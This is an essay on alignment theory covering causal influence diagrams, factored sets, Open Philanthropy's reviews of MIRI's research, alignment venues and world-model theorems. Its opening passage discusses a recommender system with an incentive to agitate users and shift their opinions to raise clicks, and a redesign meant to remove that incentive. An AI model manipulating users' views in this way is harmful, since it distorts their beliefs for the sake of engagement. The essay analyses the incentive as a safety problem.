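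Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of what the original user would click on. Political posts now score 8% and the others 10%, so the system shows the others. Leaving the user's opinions alone therefore halves the real click rate. The predictions must also describe the user before they saw any of the posts. If the model has learned from people whom earlier posts had already agitated, the old incentive will return. Even if everything works, the redesign removes only the incentive to change opinions, and the system can still change them as a side effect.

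### What "sound and complete" means for a designer

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a test rules out an incentive, no choice of numbers that fits the graph can produce it. A designer can therefore trust that result without measuring anything, as long as the graph is right. Completeness means that if a test does not rule out an incentive, some choice of numbers that fits the graph does produce it, so no test that uses only the graph can rule out more. The designer then needs the numbers to tell whether the incentive is present. For example, if agitated users clicked no more often than calm ones, the graph would be the same but the recommender would gain nothing by agitating them.

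A completeness proof for value of information must show that observing a variable can change how well the agent can do. It was already known that variables which are not d-separated can be statistically dependent, but this is not enough. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999. Everitt and colleagues found that it skipped the further step, and that its criterion, read literally, gave the wrong answer about the high school in the grades example. After they put their own proof online, two other groups, both including the causality researcher Elias Bareinboim, found the result independently.

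This supports the claim that a shared language makes mistakes easier to find. It also suggests that the theorem on value of information would have been proved without safety researchers. The response incentive and the instrumental control incentive are more clearly their own contribution. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, covered only incentives to observe variables and to intervene on them.

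The tests have several limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues list. Their 2021 results cover a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The tests cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. The tests also require knowing the graph, although designers often know much of it because they built the system and chose its objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it starts from a given graph and finds the incentives a system already has, whereas the paper's own aim is to install new ones in a running agent. The language has still spread beyond safety research. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a general survey, has a section on agent incentives that follows Everitt and colleagues' account.

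### Where causal graphs fail

All of this assumes that someone has already chosen the variables and that none of them is an exact function of the others. In their 2024 paper on factored space models, Garrabrant and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. They take a list of numbers X, its mean Y, and Z, which is Y plus independent noise. For example, X could be the energies of the particles in a gas, Y their mean, which fixes the temperature, and Z the reading on an imperfect thermometer.

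If you know the mean energy, knowing the individual energies doesn't help you predict the thermometer reading. The reading also doesn't help you work out the mean if you know the individual energies, because you can calculate the mean from them. But the reading does depend on the gas. You can check this with two particles. Suppose each has an energy of 0 or 2, and the thermometer adds 0 or 1 to the mean with equal probability. When the mean is 1, the reading is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whichever particle has energy 2. When the energies are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 whatever the thermometer reads.

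No causal graph shows all of this. The natural one has an arrow from the energies to the mean and another from the mean to the reading. Fixing the mean blocks the path between the energies and the reading, so the graph correctly shows that they are independent given the mean. But fixing the energies cannot block the direct arrow from the mean to the reading, so the graph does not show that those two are independent given the energies. If you draw the arrow to the reading from the energies instead, the graph shows the second independence but not the first. With no arrow to the reading, the graph shows both, but it also implies that the reading is unrelated to the gas.

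Adding hidden variables does not help. Since the reading depends on the gas, some open path must lead from the reading to the energies or the mean. If the path reaches the mean first, fixing the energies leaves the part between the reading and the mean open, so the graph cannot show that the reading and the mean are independent given the energies. If it reaches the energies first, fixing the mean leaves the part between the reading and the energies open, so the graph cannot show that those two are independent given the mean.

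Every independence that the natural graph implies is real, but the graph misses one. This is a fairly mild fault for influence diagrams. For example, a recommender might see every rating a film has received and also their average, which the site displays and which affects clicks. The average adds nothing for a system that can compute it, but the graph test cannot rule out that it has value of information. The designer gets a needless warning, but never a false assurance that an incentive is absent.

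The fault is more serious for anyone who wants to discover the graph from data. Discovery methods normally assume that the independences in the data are exactly those the graph implies, and here no graph meets that condition. The same problem arises whenever variables describe one thing at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the positions of the objects in it.

Garrabrant also had a reason from the study of agents. In chess, your guess about your opponent's reply affects your move, and your move affects the reply. If you treat the guess and the reply as one variable, the arrows form a loop, which Pearl's graphs do not allow. Garrabrant hoped to remove such loops by treating the guess as a coarser version of the reply. The coarse version could then come before the move and the detailed version after it. But a coarse version is a function of the detailed one, and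 causal graphs handle that relationship badly.

### From Cartesian frames to factored sets

Garrabrant's first attempt at a new formalism was the Cartesian frame, which he published online in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent can do, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. In one of its examples, a driver values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, while the highway is always worth 5. If she discovers a country road always worth 6, her table gains a row.

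The theory is mainly about how such tables relate to one another. A driver who has promised not to use the country road has fewer rows than a driver who is still free to use it, and counts as the freer driver's subagent. A sales department is a subagent of its company in the same sense. The same worlds can appear in many different tables, so the modeller can move the line between agent and environment. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopted frames because they separate the agent from its environment but still leave it embedded in the world. Frames are the same objects that mathematicians already knew as Chu spaces, so the mathematics was not wholly new.

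Garrabrant thought Cartesian frames mostly failed to capture time. They also assumed that one can change the agent's choice without changing the environment. When important concepts don't fit together, he tends to look for more basic ones, so he asked under what conditions a set of possibilities is a product of separate parts.

His answer was the factorisation. A variable can be thought of as a question that sorts the possible worlds into groups by their answer. A factorisation is a set of these questions, called factors, for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. For the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11, any two of the questions "what is the first digit?", "what is the second digit?" and "do the digits match?" form a factorisation. The single question "which world is it?" also forms one, which makes four in total. Eight worlds have 1,681 factorisations, and sixteen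 have more than 181 billion.

Garrabrant searched for this sequence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which had about 300,000 entries, and did not find it. He told Filan that this seemed "a very objective test" of whether other people had already studied the idea. Few inventors of formalisms can check novelty this well, although the sequence's absence is no evidence that the idea is useful.

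A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds together with one of its factorisations. Factors do a different job from the nodes of a causal graph, and it helps to think of them as independent sources of randomness. If rain affects whether the grass is wet, "rain" and "wet grass" cannot both be factors, since they are not independent. The remaining concepts need only a sentence or two each:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which you can work out its value.
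- Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history.

If the factors are two coin tosses, the variable "do the coins match?" has both tosses in its history, so it comes after each of them. Learning a fact can change a variable's history. Once you know that the coins match, seeing the first coin also tells you the second, so the history of each coin now contains both tosses. In general, a variable's history given a known fact is the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements. The set must determine the variable once the fact is known, and the fact must split into one condition on the factors in the set and a separate condition on the others. "The coins match" doesn't split into separate conditions on each coin, so each history must include both.

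### Blue, green and grue

Pearl's method of inferring causes from data takes the variables as given, so it cannot correct a wrong choice of variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason well about the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to infer the variables too, and he illustrated this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and the number and the colour are independent. Call the symbol "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. A person who thinks in terms of number and grueness can describe every symbol exactly, yet these seem to be the wrong concepts. Suppose the symbol is 1 with probability 60% and blue with probability 80%:

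| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 32% | 48% |
| Green | 8% | 12% |

Knowing the number doesn't help you predict the colour, but it helps a lot in predicting grueness, since 80% of the 1s are grue and only 20% of the 0s are. Grueness also depends on the colour.

This implies that number and colour are more basic than grueness. Number and colour are independent, so we assume that their histories share no factor. Colour and grueness together determine number, so every factor in number's history must also be in the history of colour or grueness. None of these factors can be in colour's history, so they must all be in the history of grueness. By the same argument with number and colour swapped, the history of grueness also contains all of colour's factors. Grueness therefore comes after both. Someone who started with only number and grueness could invent the concept of colour by combining the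 two, and would then find that colour is independent of number.

When two variables depend on each other, as number and grueness do, Pearl's method cannot determine which comes first. Garrabrant's method can, because it also includes variables that nobody has named yet. He suggests that this might one day help people understand neural networks, if individual neurons are, like grueness, mixtures of more basic concepts.

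But the inference fails if the probabilities are too even. If all four symbols are equally likely, any two of number, colour and grueness are independent. By the argument above, the number's history is part of the grueness's history, but because the two are now independent, their histories can share no factor. The number's history would then have to be empty, which would mean that the number never varies, but it does. Garrabrant says that his framework has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely possibilities. He had hoped to use it with logical induction to work out which mathematical facts depend on which, and a logical inductor will probably often produce such even odds. He has suggested recording a problem's symmetries along with its factors, but did not know how inference would then work.

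### A theorem that includes d-separation

Two variables can be independent in data by coincidence. When two fair coins are tossed, the result of the first is independent of whether they match. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, seeing heads on the first raises the chance of a match to 51%, and seeing tails lowers it to 49%. The two tosses remain independent of each other whatever the coins' biases. Structural independence is meant to capture only independence that holds when the probabilities change in this way.

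Garrabrant proved in 2021 that, for finite sets, two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given that third variable under every assignment of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. In a 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues added that the independence is structural if it survives every small change to the probabilities, so you need not check every assignment.

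A single model now handles all three cases of the gas example. The small version has three factors, one for each particle and one for the thermometer's noise. Once you know the mean, the reading depends only on the noise and the energies depend only on the particles, so they share no factor. Once you know the energies, the mean can no longer vary, so its history is empty and it shares no factor with anything. If you know nothing, the reading's history includes both particles, so the reading depends on the gas.

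Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph of finite variables into a factored space. For rain and wet grass, there are three factors: whether it rains, whether the grass would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it did not. Whether it rains determines which of the other two factors gives the actual state of the grass. In this space, variables from the graph are structurally independent exactly when they are d-separated, and one variable comes strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The classical theorem that d-separation finds all the independences a graph implies, and no others, is therefore a special case of the new theorem, which also covers any function of the graph's variables, such as a sum or a mean.

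This generality makes the models large. Each combination of values that a variable's causes can take needs its own factor, so a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 factors, whereas a graph needs ten arrows.

### Repair and replacement

Other researchers have tried to deal with the same fault while keeping causal graphs. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss three of these repairs:

| Response | What it does | What it lacks |
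|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Uses a separate causal model for each level of detail, with rules for translating between them | One model in which to compare variables from different levels |
| Constraint models | Add exact equations between a fixed set of variables | A rule for reading off independences |
| D-separation with a capital D (1990) | Extends the ordinary rule to variables that their causes fully determine | Some independences, including the one between the mean and the reading |
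| Factored space models | Start from independent factors and treat every function of them as a variable | Decision and utility nodes, compact diagrams and practical algorithms |

Garrabrant and colleagues, who criticise the repairs, also proposed the replacement, but the gas example bears out their most important criticism. Thirty-four years after the capital-D rule was introduced, they could still point to a simple independence that it misses. But researchers have already used one of the repairs, causal abstraction, to interpret neural networks, while Garrabrant and colleagues mention interpreting networks only as something they would like to try, so someone with a network to analyse today would do better with causal abstraction.

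The replacement also makes sense of some "what if" questions that graphs handle oddly. Suppose both particles have energy 2 and you ask what would have happened if the mean had been 1. Pearl's procedure deletes the rule for the mean and sets it to 1, but leaves both energies at 2, so "the mean" is no longer their mean. In a factored set, you have to change the particles' energies to change the mean, and either particle could have had less energy. So you can't say what the first particle's energy would have been, but you can say what the thermometer would have shown, because its reading depends on the particles only through their mean. Garrabrant's 2021 paper defines which questions have a clear answer.

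The two approaches also treat observation differently. In an influence diagram, the modeller specifies what the agent observes by drawing an arrow. Garrabrant instead defines observation as a checkable property. An agent observes a fact if its choice has no effect on whether the fact is true and, when the fact is false, no effect on anything the agent cares about. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you can see the money, but you do not observe it in this sense, because the predictor decided whether to put it there based on a prediction of your choice. An influence diagram with an arrow from the box to the decision would hide this difficulty by marking the money as observed.

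Influence diagrams let a designer quickly check whether a system has an incentive to manipulate its users. The papers on factored sets contain no comparable method.

### What factored sets still lack

Garrabrant's original theory covers only finite sets, and some of it fails for infinite ones. One example is the set of endless strings of 0s and 1s, with each digit as a factor. If the digits are independent, the string of all 0s and the string of all 1s cannot both have positive probability. "Is every digit 0?" and "is every digit 1?" are therefore statistically independent under every allowed assignment of probabilities, even though both questions depend on every digit. A question's history, the smallest set of digits that determines its answer, may also not exist. Any endless tail of a string, however late it starts, determines whether the string contains finitely many 1s, so no smallest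 set does.

Others have since filled much of this gap. The post *countable factored spaces* extends the theory to countably many factors, and *the fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* extends the main theorem to the general case. Garrabrant hoped that work on infinite sets would lead to a theory of continuous time and perhaps to applications in physics.

Inference is a bigger problem. People who use causal graphs have had working algorithms for decades. Garrabrant worked out the order of variables by hand in two small examples, but did not know whether a computer could always do so, even in principle. To show that one variable need not come before another, a program could search for a factored set that fits the data and has them in a different order. If the program hasn't found one, it can't conclude that none exists, because such a set may have more states than anyone can observe,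 and he knew of no upper limit on how many. In one of his examples, the data distinguish eight possibilities, but his model has twelve states.

The new formalism is also hard to draw. A graph of the factors would be a row of unconnected dots. The interesting structure is in the variables built from the factors, and there are far too many of those to draw. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible worlds, and every way of sorting those worlds into groups is a variable. Garrabrant admitted to Filan that he still pictured a causal graph when he thought about one of his own examples. He called this a bad sign, though not a strong one, given how new the formalism was.

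### Why the 2024 paper went back to Pearl

Early in his 2021 paper, Garrabrant takes "our leave of Pearl". The 2024 paper uses much the same mathematics but puts it in the standard language of random variables and Bayesian networks, and presents its main result as a generalisation of the d-separation theorem. Other people did most of the translation. Matthias Mayer rewrote the formalism and found a more elegant proof, and Magdalena Wache worked out the relation to Bayesian networks and wrote most of the paper.

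The translation makes the new theory easier to trust because it lets readers check the theory against d-separation, a standard that came from Pearl's field, not from the inventor. The paper proves that factored spaces agree with d-separation on ordinary causal graphs. Disagreement would have meant something was wrong with factored spaces. Specialists in causality can also see that they would gain a rule that still works when some variables are functions of others.

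Setting out to generalise d-separation would not necessarily have saved Garrabrant time. People who wanted to repair causal graphs had kept the graph, and he gave it up because he was thinking about agents and time. His new formalism led to a generalisation that the attempts at repair had missed, but it has not yet given him what he was looking for. He told Filan that factored sets had left him "a little more confused" than before about how to define an agent. Everitt and colleagues never had to answer that question, because in an influence diagram the modeller decides where the agent is.

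## Whether the interest of reviewers and collaborators is evidence of value

Specialists in causality could check factored sets more easily once Garrabrant's colleagues had translated factored sets into the language of Bayesian networks. People who adapt known mathematics have such readers from the start, and they find reviewers and co-authors more easily. Experts may take an interest because they recognise good work, or they may just like work that resembles their own. If they just like familiar work, their indifference to a new formalism is weak evidence about its value.

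The best evidence comes from 2016, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. Its staff found MIRI's research so hard to judge that they organised an extensive review.

### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most notable recent results and received five, all in highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the largest part of MIRI's agenda. Four were about uncertainty over logical facts, and the fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would be likely to achieve.

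Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda.

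*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints the questions for the reviews. Outside reviewers had to judge whether the papers' arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. Only the advisers had to say whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI.

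Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy gathered from its advisers that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce as much in one to three years. Most of the advisers doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

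Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. For example, it valued MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem and wanted some people in the field to think differently from the rest. It also called its view of the agenda's relevance tentative.

### What the reviewers liked and disliked

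Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that reviewers' praise for the technical work and their interest in it as safety research did not always coincide.

They most admired a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about programs that check proofs about new versions of themselves before installing them. Gödel's theorems show that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so such a program cannot simply trust every proof in its own system. Fallenstein and Kumar used an existing theorem prover to build a tower of systems. Each system can trust proofs from the level below, but needs a stronger assumption that very large infinite sets exist. The outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One adviser called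 it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected AI systems to rely on heuristics instead of proofs.

Another paper dealt with predicting the results of calculations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. This resembles online learning with delayed feedback, an established subject, and the outside reviewers judged the paper by that subject's standards. Both were experts in it, but they disagreed about how new and how difficult the work was. One found gaps in the main proof, said the existing framework would have been sufficient, and pointed to earlier results that already allowed unlimited delays. The other knew of no such results. The first thought an expert could reproduce the paper's results in a couple of weeks, while the second thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

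Soares admitted that the proof was lax, and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. But he pointed out that a standard method suggested by the first reviewer fails on an example in the paper. There, a fair coin toss decides a run of outcomes. If it lands heads, the standard method assigns heads a probability close to 1 by the end of the run, even though the toss was fair. The paper looked familiar enough that an expert recommended a standard method that does not solve its problem.

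The third paper gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. For example, if two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. One outside reviewer, who disclosed working on another approach to decisions under limited computation, found this one less interesting. This reviewer objected that the algorithm was extremely slow and suspected that nobody could compute how close an estimate was to its final value. The other outside reviewer wanted a theory that gives a remote digit of pi about a 1 in 10 chance of being a 7, while the probabilities of all ten digits still add up to 1, and was "not extremely impressed" by the paper's attempt.

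Soares thought of the papers on delays and on logical relations as a single result. The simplest way to learn frequencies, such as how often 7s occur, conflicted with the simplest way to respect logic, and he found this conflict more interesting than either algorithm. The adviser who reviewed the paper on logical relations expected little from it, but noticed the conflict and thought something might come of it. MIRI's attempts to combine the two methods did lead to logical induction. In the long run, logical induction does what the second outside reviewer wanted for the digits of pi, but it also has both faults the first outside reviewer complained about.

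The adviser had therefore recognised the promising part of work that was not to their taste. The reviewers were better at judging the papers than the line of research behind them, partly because they had to assess each paper separately.

### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky argued that the ideas most useful for safety would have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. If he is right, a low score for difficulty is not a bad sign. But bad work can look easy too, so his argument makes such scores less informative without giving any reason to think well of the papers.

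Soares predicted how outside reviewers would rate each paper:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that reason about themselves | 10% | 65% | 25% | Very few people could have done it |
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear or fairly clear, but not very interesting |
| Predictions with long delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Simple results, with gaps in the proofs |

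Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would not be excited, but he gave the best-received paper only a 10% chance of a good review and expected no serious technical flaws. MIRI's explanation was that outsiders needed far more discussion to appreciate its work. One critic replied online that this made MIRI sound like a mystical tradition, since Dewey had worked with MIRI before and was still not convinced after 100 hours. Soares accepted part of the blame, saying that he had explained himself badly and that Dewey had come away with very different ideas from the ones Soares meant.

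### Dewey's argument from the lack of advocates

In 2017 Dewey wrote that HRAD had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He thought outside researchers would recognise good basic science even if its style was unusual, and would be more interested if it applied to systems like those they were building.

He combined this with his doubts about applying complete theories to real systems. He gave HRAD about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which might leave little for HRAD to add.

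A lack of advocates is weaker evidence against a research programme if promising work often lacks them too. Suppose you initially give a programme a 30% chance of being promising, and 90% of unpromising programmes lack advocates. If only 20% of promising programmes lack them, finding none should lower your estimate to about 9%. But if 80% of promising programmes lack them, because the work is unfamiliar, your estimate should fall only to about 28%.

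Dewey accepted that social factors explained some of the lack of interest. MIRI was outside academia, its researchers wrote in an unusual way, and Open Philanthropy had complained that MIRI's manner made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. But Dewey did not think this was the whole explanation. The reviewers mostly described the papers accurately, and some of them praised the paper on self-reasoning programs, which he would not expect from people reacting to MIRI's reputation. He also knew the technical advisers well and trusted that their opinions came from their technical judgment.

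His best reason was that other topics from MIRI had attracted researchers. People at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley were working on how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction. MIRI had the same awkward manners when it presented those topics as when it presented HRAD, so manners alone cannot explain why HRAD attracted less interest.

However, this comparison does not separate value from familiarity. Researchers in Berkeley could study the off switch with game theory and inverse reinforcement learning, which they already knew. Nobody had a comparable theory for uncertainty about theorems. The topics that spread were the ones that existing mathematics could express, as we would expect if reviewers and collaborators prefer what they know.

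MIRI's preference for uncrowded topics also weakens the argument, since an organisation that avoids popular problems will have few advocates at first, whether or not it chooses well.

### Decision theory and the 2017 grant

Dewey did not count a lack of advocates against MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure the work was a major advance in philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously, and partly because of the absence of good objections. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He considered making the same argument for HRAD, but decided against it because he knew of no similar experts who had evaluated HRAD and thought highly of it.

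Later that year, Open Philanthropy found a machine learning researcher who wrote a very positive review of logical induction, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was rated highly by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with these qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

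In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It cited the review as one of two main reasons. The other was that it had by then made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted the passage about the review. The critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition lost $1,000 on a bet that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable.

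The new grant was for $1.25 million a year, less than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now had more confidence that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Such a chance can justify a large grant even if the work will probably fail.

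One expert's enthusiasm is also weaker evidence if many people were asked. Suppose each qualified expert has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about mediocre work. If a funder consults 20 of them independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be enthusiastic. The grant page does not give the number of people consulted. Still, the review counts against Dewey's argument, because it came from the kind of person whose absence he had treated as evidence.

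Later grants are weaker evidence about the research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years, though its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little. It gave $7.7 million more in 2020.

### Working alone

Garrabrant liked working alone because it stopped him from averaging his views with other people's. In his interview with Filan, he granted that other people provide feedback and keep your thinking grounded, but said that ideas can flow less freely as a result. He added that he might want to change back later.

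Averaging helps when everyone is estimating the same quantity, because individual errors tend to cancel. It helps much less when a field needs one person to have a good unusual idea. Suppose ten researchers independently try different approaches, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, but it falls to at most 10% if they all settle on a compromise that is no better than any of the originals.

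But the field only benefits if someone can tell which of the ten approaches succeeded. This is the main argument against isolation, and the 2016 review supports it. An outside reviewer found gaps in a proof by three MIRI researchers, including Garrabrant, and the clarifications followed. Filan also suggested that regular contact leads people to develop a common language, which can help ideas spread.

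Isolation therefore does less harm while someone is looking for an idea than after they have found one and need other people to check it. Defenders of MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most new results private have argued that little was lost, because few outsiders had checked its work even when it was public. If so, publishing alone had not brought MIRI enough criticism.

### Usefulness, training and neglect

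A funder who asks whether experts are interested in a subject may want to know whether it will make AI safer, whether people learn from studying it, or whether it needs more researchers. Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, gave separate scores for these in 2020. Critch rated ten research areas out of 10 by how much contributions to them would help prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence, how much people would learn from them, and how neglected they were. These are five of the ten:

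| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

By Critch's scores, which Critch called entirely subjective, agent foundations was both the most neglected and the most educational of the ten areas in 2020. Critch thought it did the best job of questioning assumptions that might be wrong. Critch gave it a low score for helpfulness out of worry that people could misuse a better understanding of agents, for example to manipulate public opinion, and not because the work seemed poor or irrelevant. Critch thought that work aimed at particular ethical problems could be extremely helpful.

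These scores don't support the idea that popular research is more useful. Across the ten areas, the more neglected ones tended to score higher for helpfulness, with a correlation of about 0.5. Preference learning, the area closest to inverse reinforcement learning, was the least neglected in 2020 and tied for the lowest helpfulness score. The scores are one person's opinion of ten areas, so they are weak evidence, but they show that an informed researcher can value a subject without expecting it to be popular.

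Dewey thought HRAD was much less useful than other alignment work for building the field, because so few AI researchers supported it. This is compatible with Critch's high score for educational value, since a subject can teach a lot to the few people who study it. Dewey also counted neglect in HRAD's favour. If the work turned out to matter, few other funders would have paid for it, so he wanted enough of it to continue to show whether it did. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this.

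### New venues for alignment theory

Critch estimated that MIRI produced about half of the world's progress in agent foundations. Most of the other work Critch recommended came from Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke and Joe Halpern's at Cornell. In a field this small, it is hard to find a reviewer who understands a paper and is not a colleague of its author.

Theorists have since begun to organise their own meetings. ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment, began in 2024. The 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY, had more than 100 participants and its own proceedings, according to a copy of the conference page on Longterm Wiki. *Announcing ILIADIII Aeneid* invited 150 to 200 people to a third meeting in Berkeley in August 2026. The same organisers planned a conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* lists logical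 induction, causality and learning theory among its topics, so the conference brings together people who invent, adapt and generalise formalisms.

Established conferences have also published some work on alignment. AAAI (2025), one of the main AI conferences, published the papers from a special track on the subject.

A new journal may matter more for peer review. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement from early 2026, says that the journal will at first lean towards conceptual and theoretical work. The journal's founders want to fix a problem with online forums, where a few popular posts get close scrutiny and most work gets no deep expert review. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* adds that academic institutions generally do not reward experts for reviewing informally. The announcement includes biographies of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Victoria Krakovna of Google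 DeepMind and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI.

Reviewers of alignment theory can check whether a theorem is correct and whether someone has proved it before. They are less able to judge whether the subject is worth studying, since people who agree to review such work probably already think it is.

*An Alignment Journal* may also prefer familiar kinds of work. One reader hoped it would publish speculative investigations that ordinary journals probably could not. Jess Riedel, a physicist and one of the two managing editors, was wary of philosophical work without fairly objective standards, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal. Riedel wanted to know whether reviewers could improve such work. This caution is sensible for a journal that needs a reputation, but it favours people who can state their results as theorems in a known theory. A new bound for a bandit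 problem would be easier to publish there than a new account of what it means to aim an AI system, even if the new account mattered more.

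## What each approach has produced since 2016

The interest of reviewers is at best an indirect sign that a line of work is valuable. After ten years there are also results to look at, and we can ask the same four questions about each line:

- Has anyone used it to prove something about a named safety question?
- Has anyone used it on a trained model?
- Have people outside the founding group extended it?
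- Has it cleared up a confusion that other people shared?

### Whether capable agents need a model of the world

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which people often take to mean that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. The theorem proves much less, and even a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy it. So it remained unclear whether a capable agent has to learn how its world works or can rely on well-trained responses alone.

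*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) answers a version of this question using causal influence diagrams. The agent makes a single decision in an environment that may have changed since its training. It receives a description of the change and must choose well without retraining, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain broad kind, its choices reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the outcome. The only exceptions are environments with very finely tuned parameters.

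A small example shows how choices can reveal this much. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, and the actual chance is 20%. We tell the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now q + 0.2 × (1 − q), which reaches 50% when q is 37.5%. An observer who does not know the weather can raise q until the agent takes its umbrella, then work backwards to the 20%. Suppose we then say the machine will also fill the sky with clouds, and the agent now takes its umbrella once q passes about 17%. The clouds must have raised the chance of rain to 40%, so clouds cause rain. Forcing a barometer to read low instead would leave the switching point at 37.5%.

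If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. Their theorems apply to an agent that makes predictions but not to one that acts on the world over many steps, because they do not cover decisions that affect the outcome by changing the environment.

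*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by studying an agent that pursues many goals in one environment, a Markov decision process without a reward function. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal up to some length, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

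Richens and colleagues extract the agent's knowledge by giving it either-or goals. Imagine a robot with a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot must either press a red button and then get at most k openings in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then get more than k. Its first move commits it to one option. A good robot will press blue if k is 10 and red if k is 50, and a perfect one will switch at 30. By watching the first move for each k, we can estimate how often the door opens without seeing the door.

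If p is the true probability, n the greatest number of sub-goals and δ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. The bound would be about as small for an agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 sub-goals. However, Richens and colleagues proved, by constructing an example, that an agent that only has to do well on the very next step does not need to know any of these probabilities.

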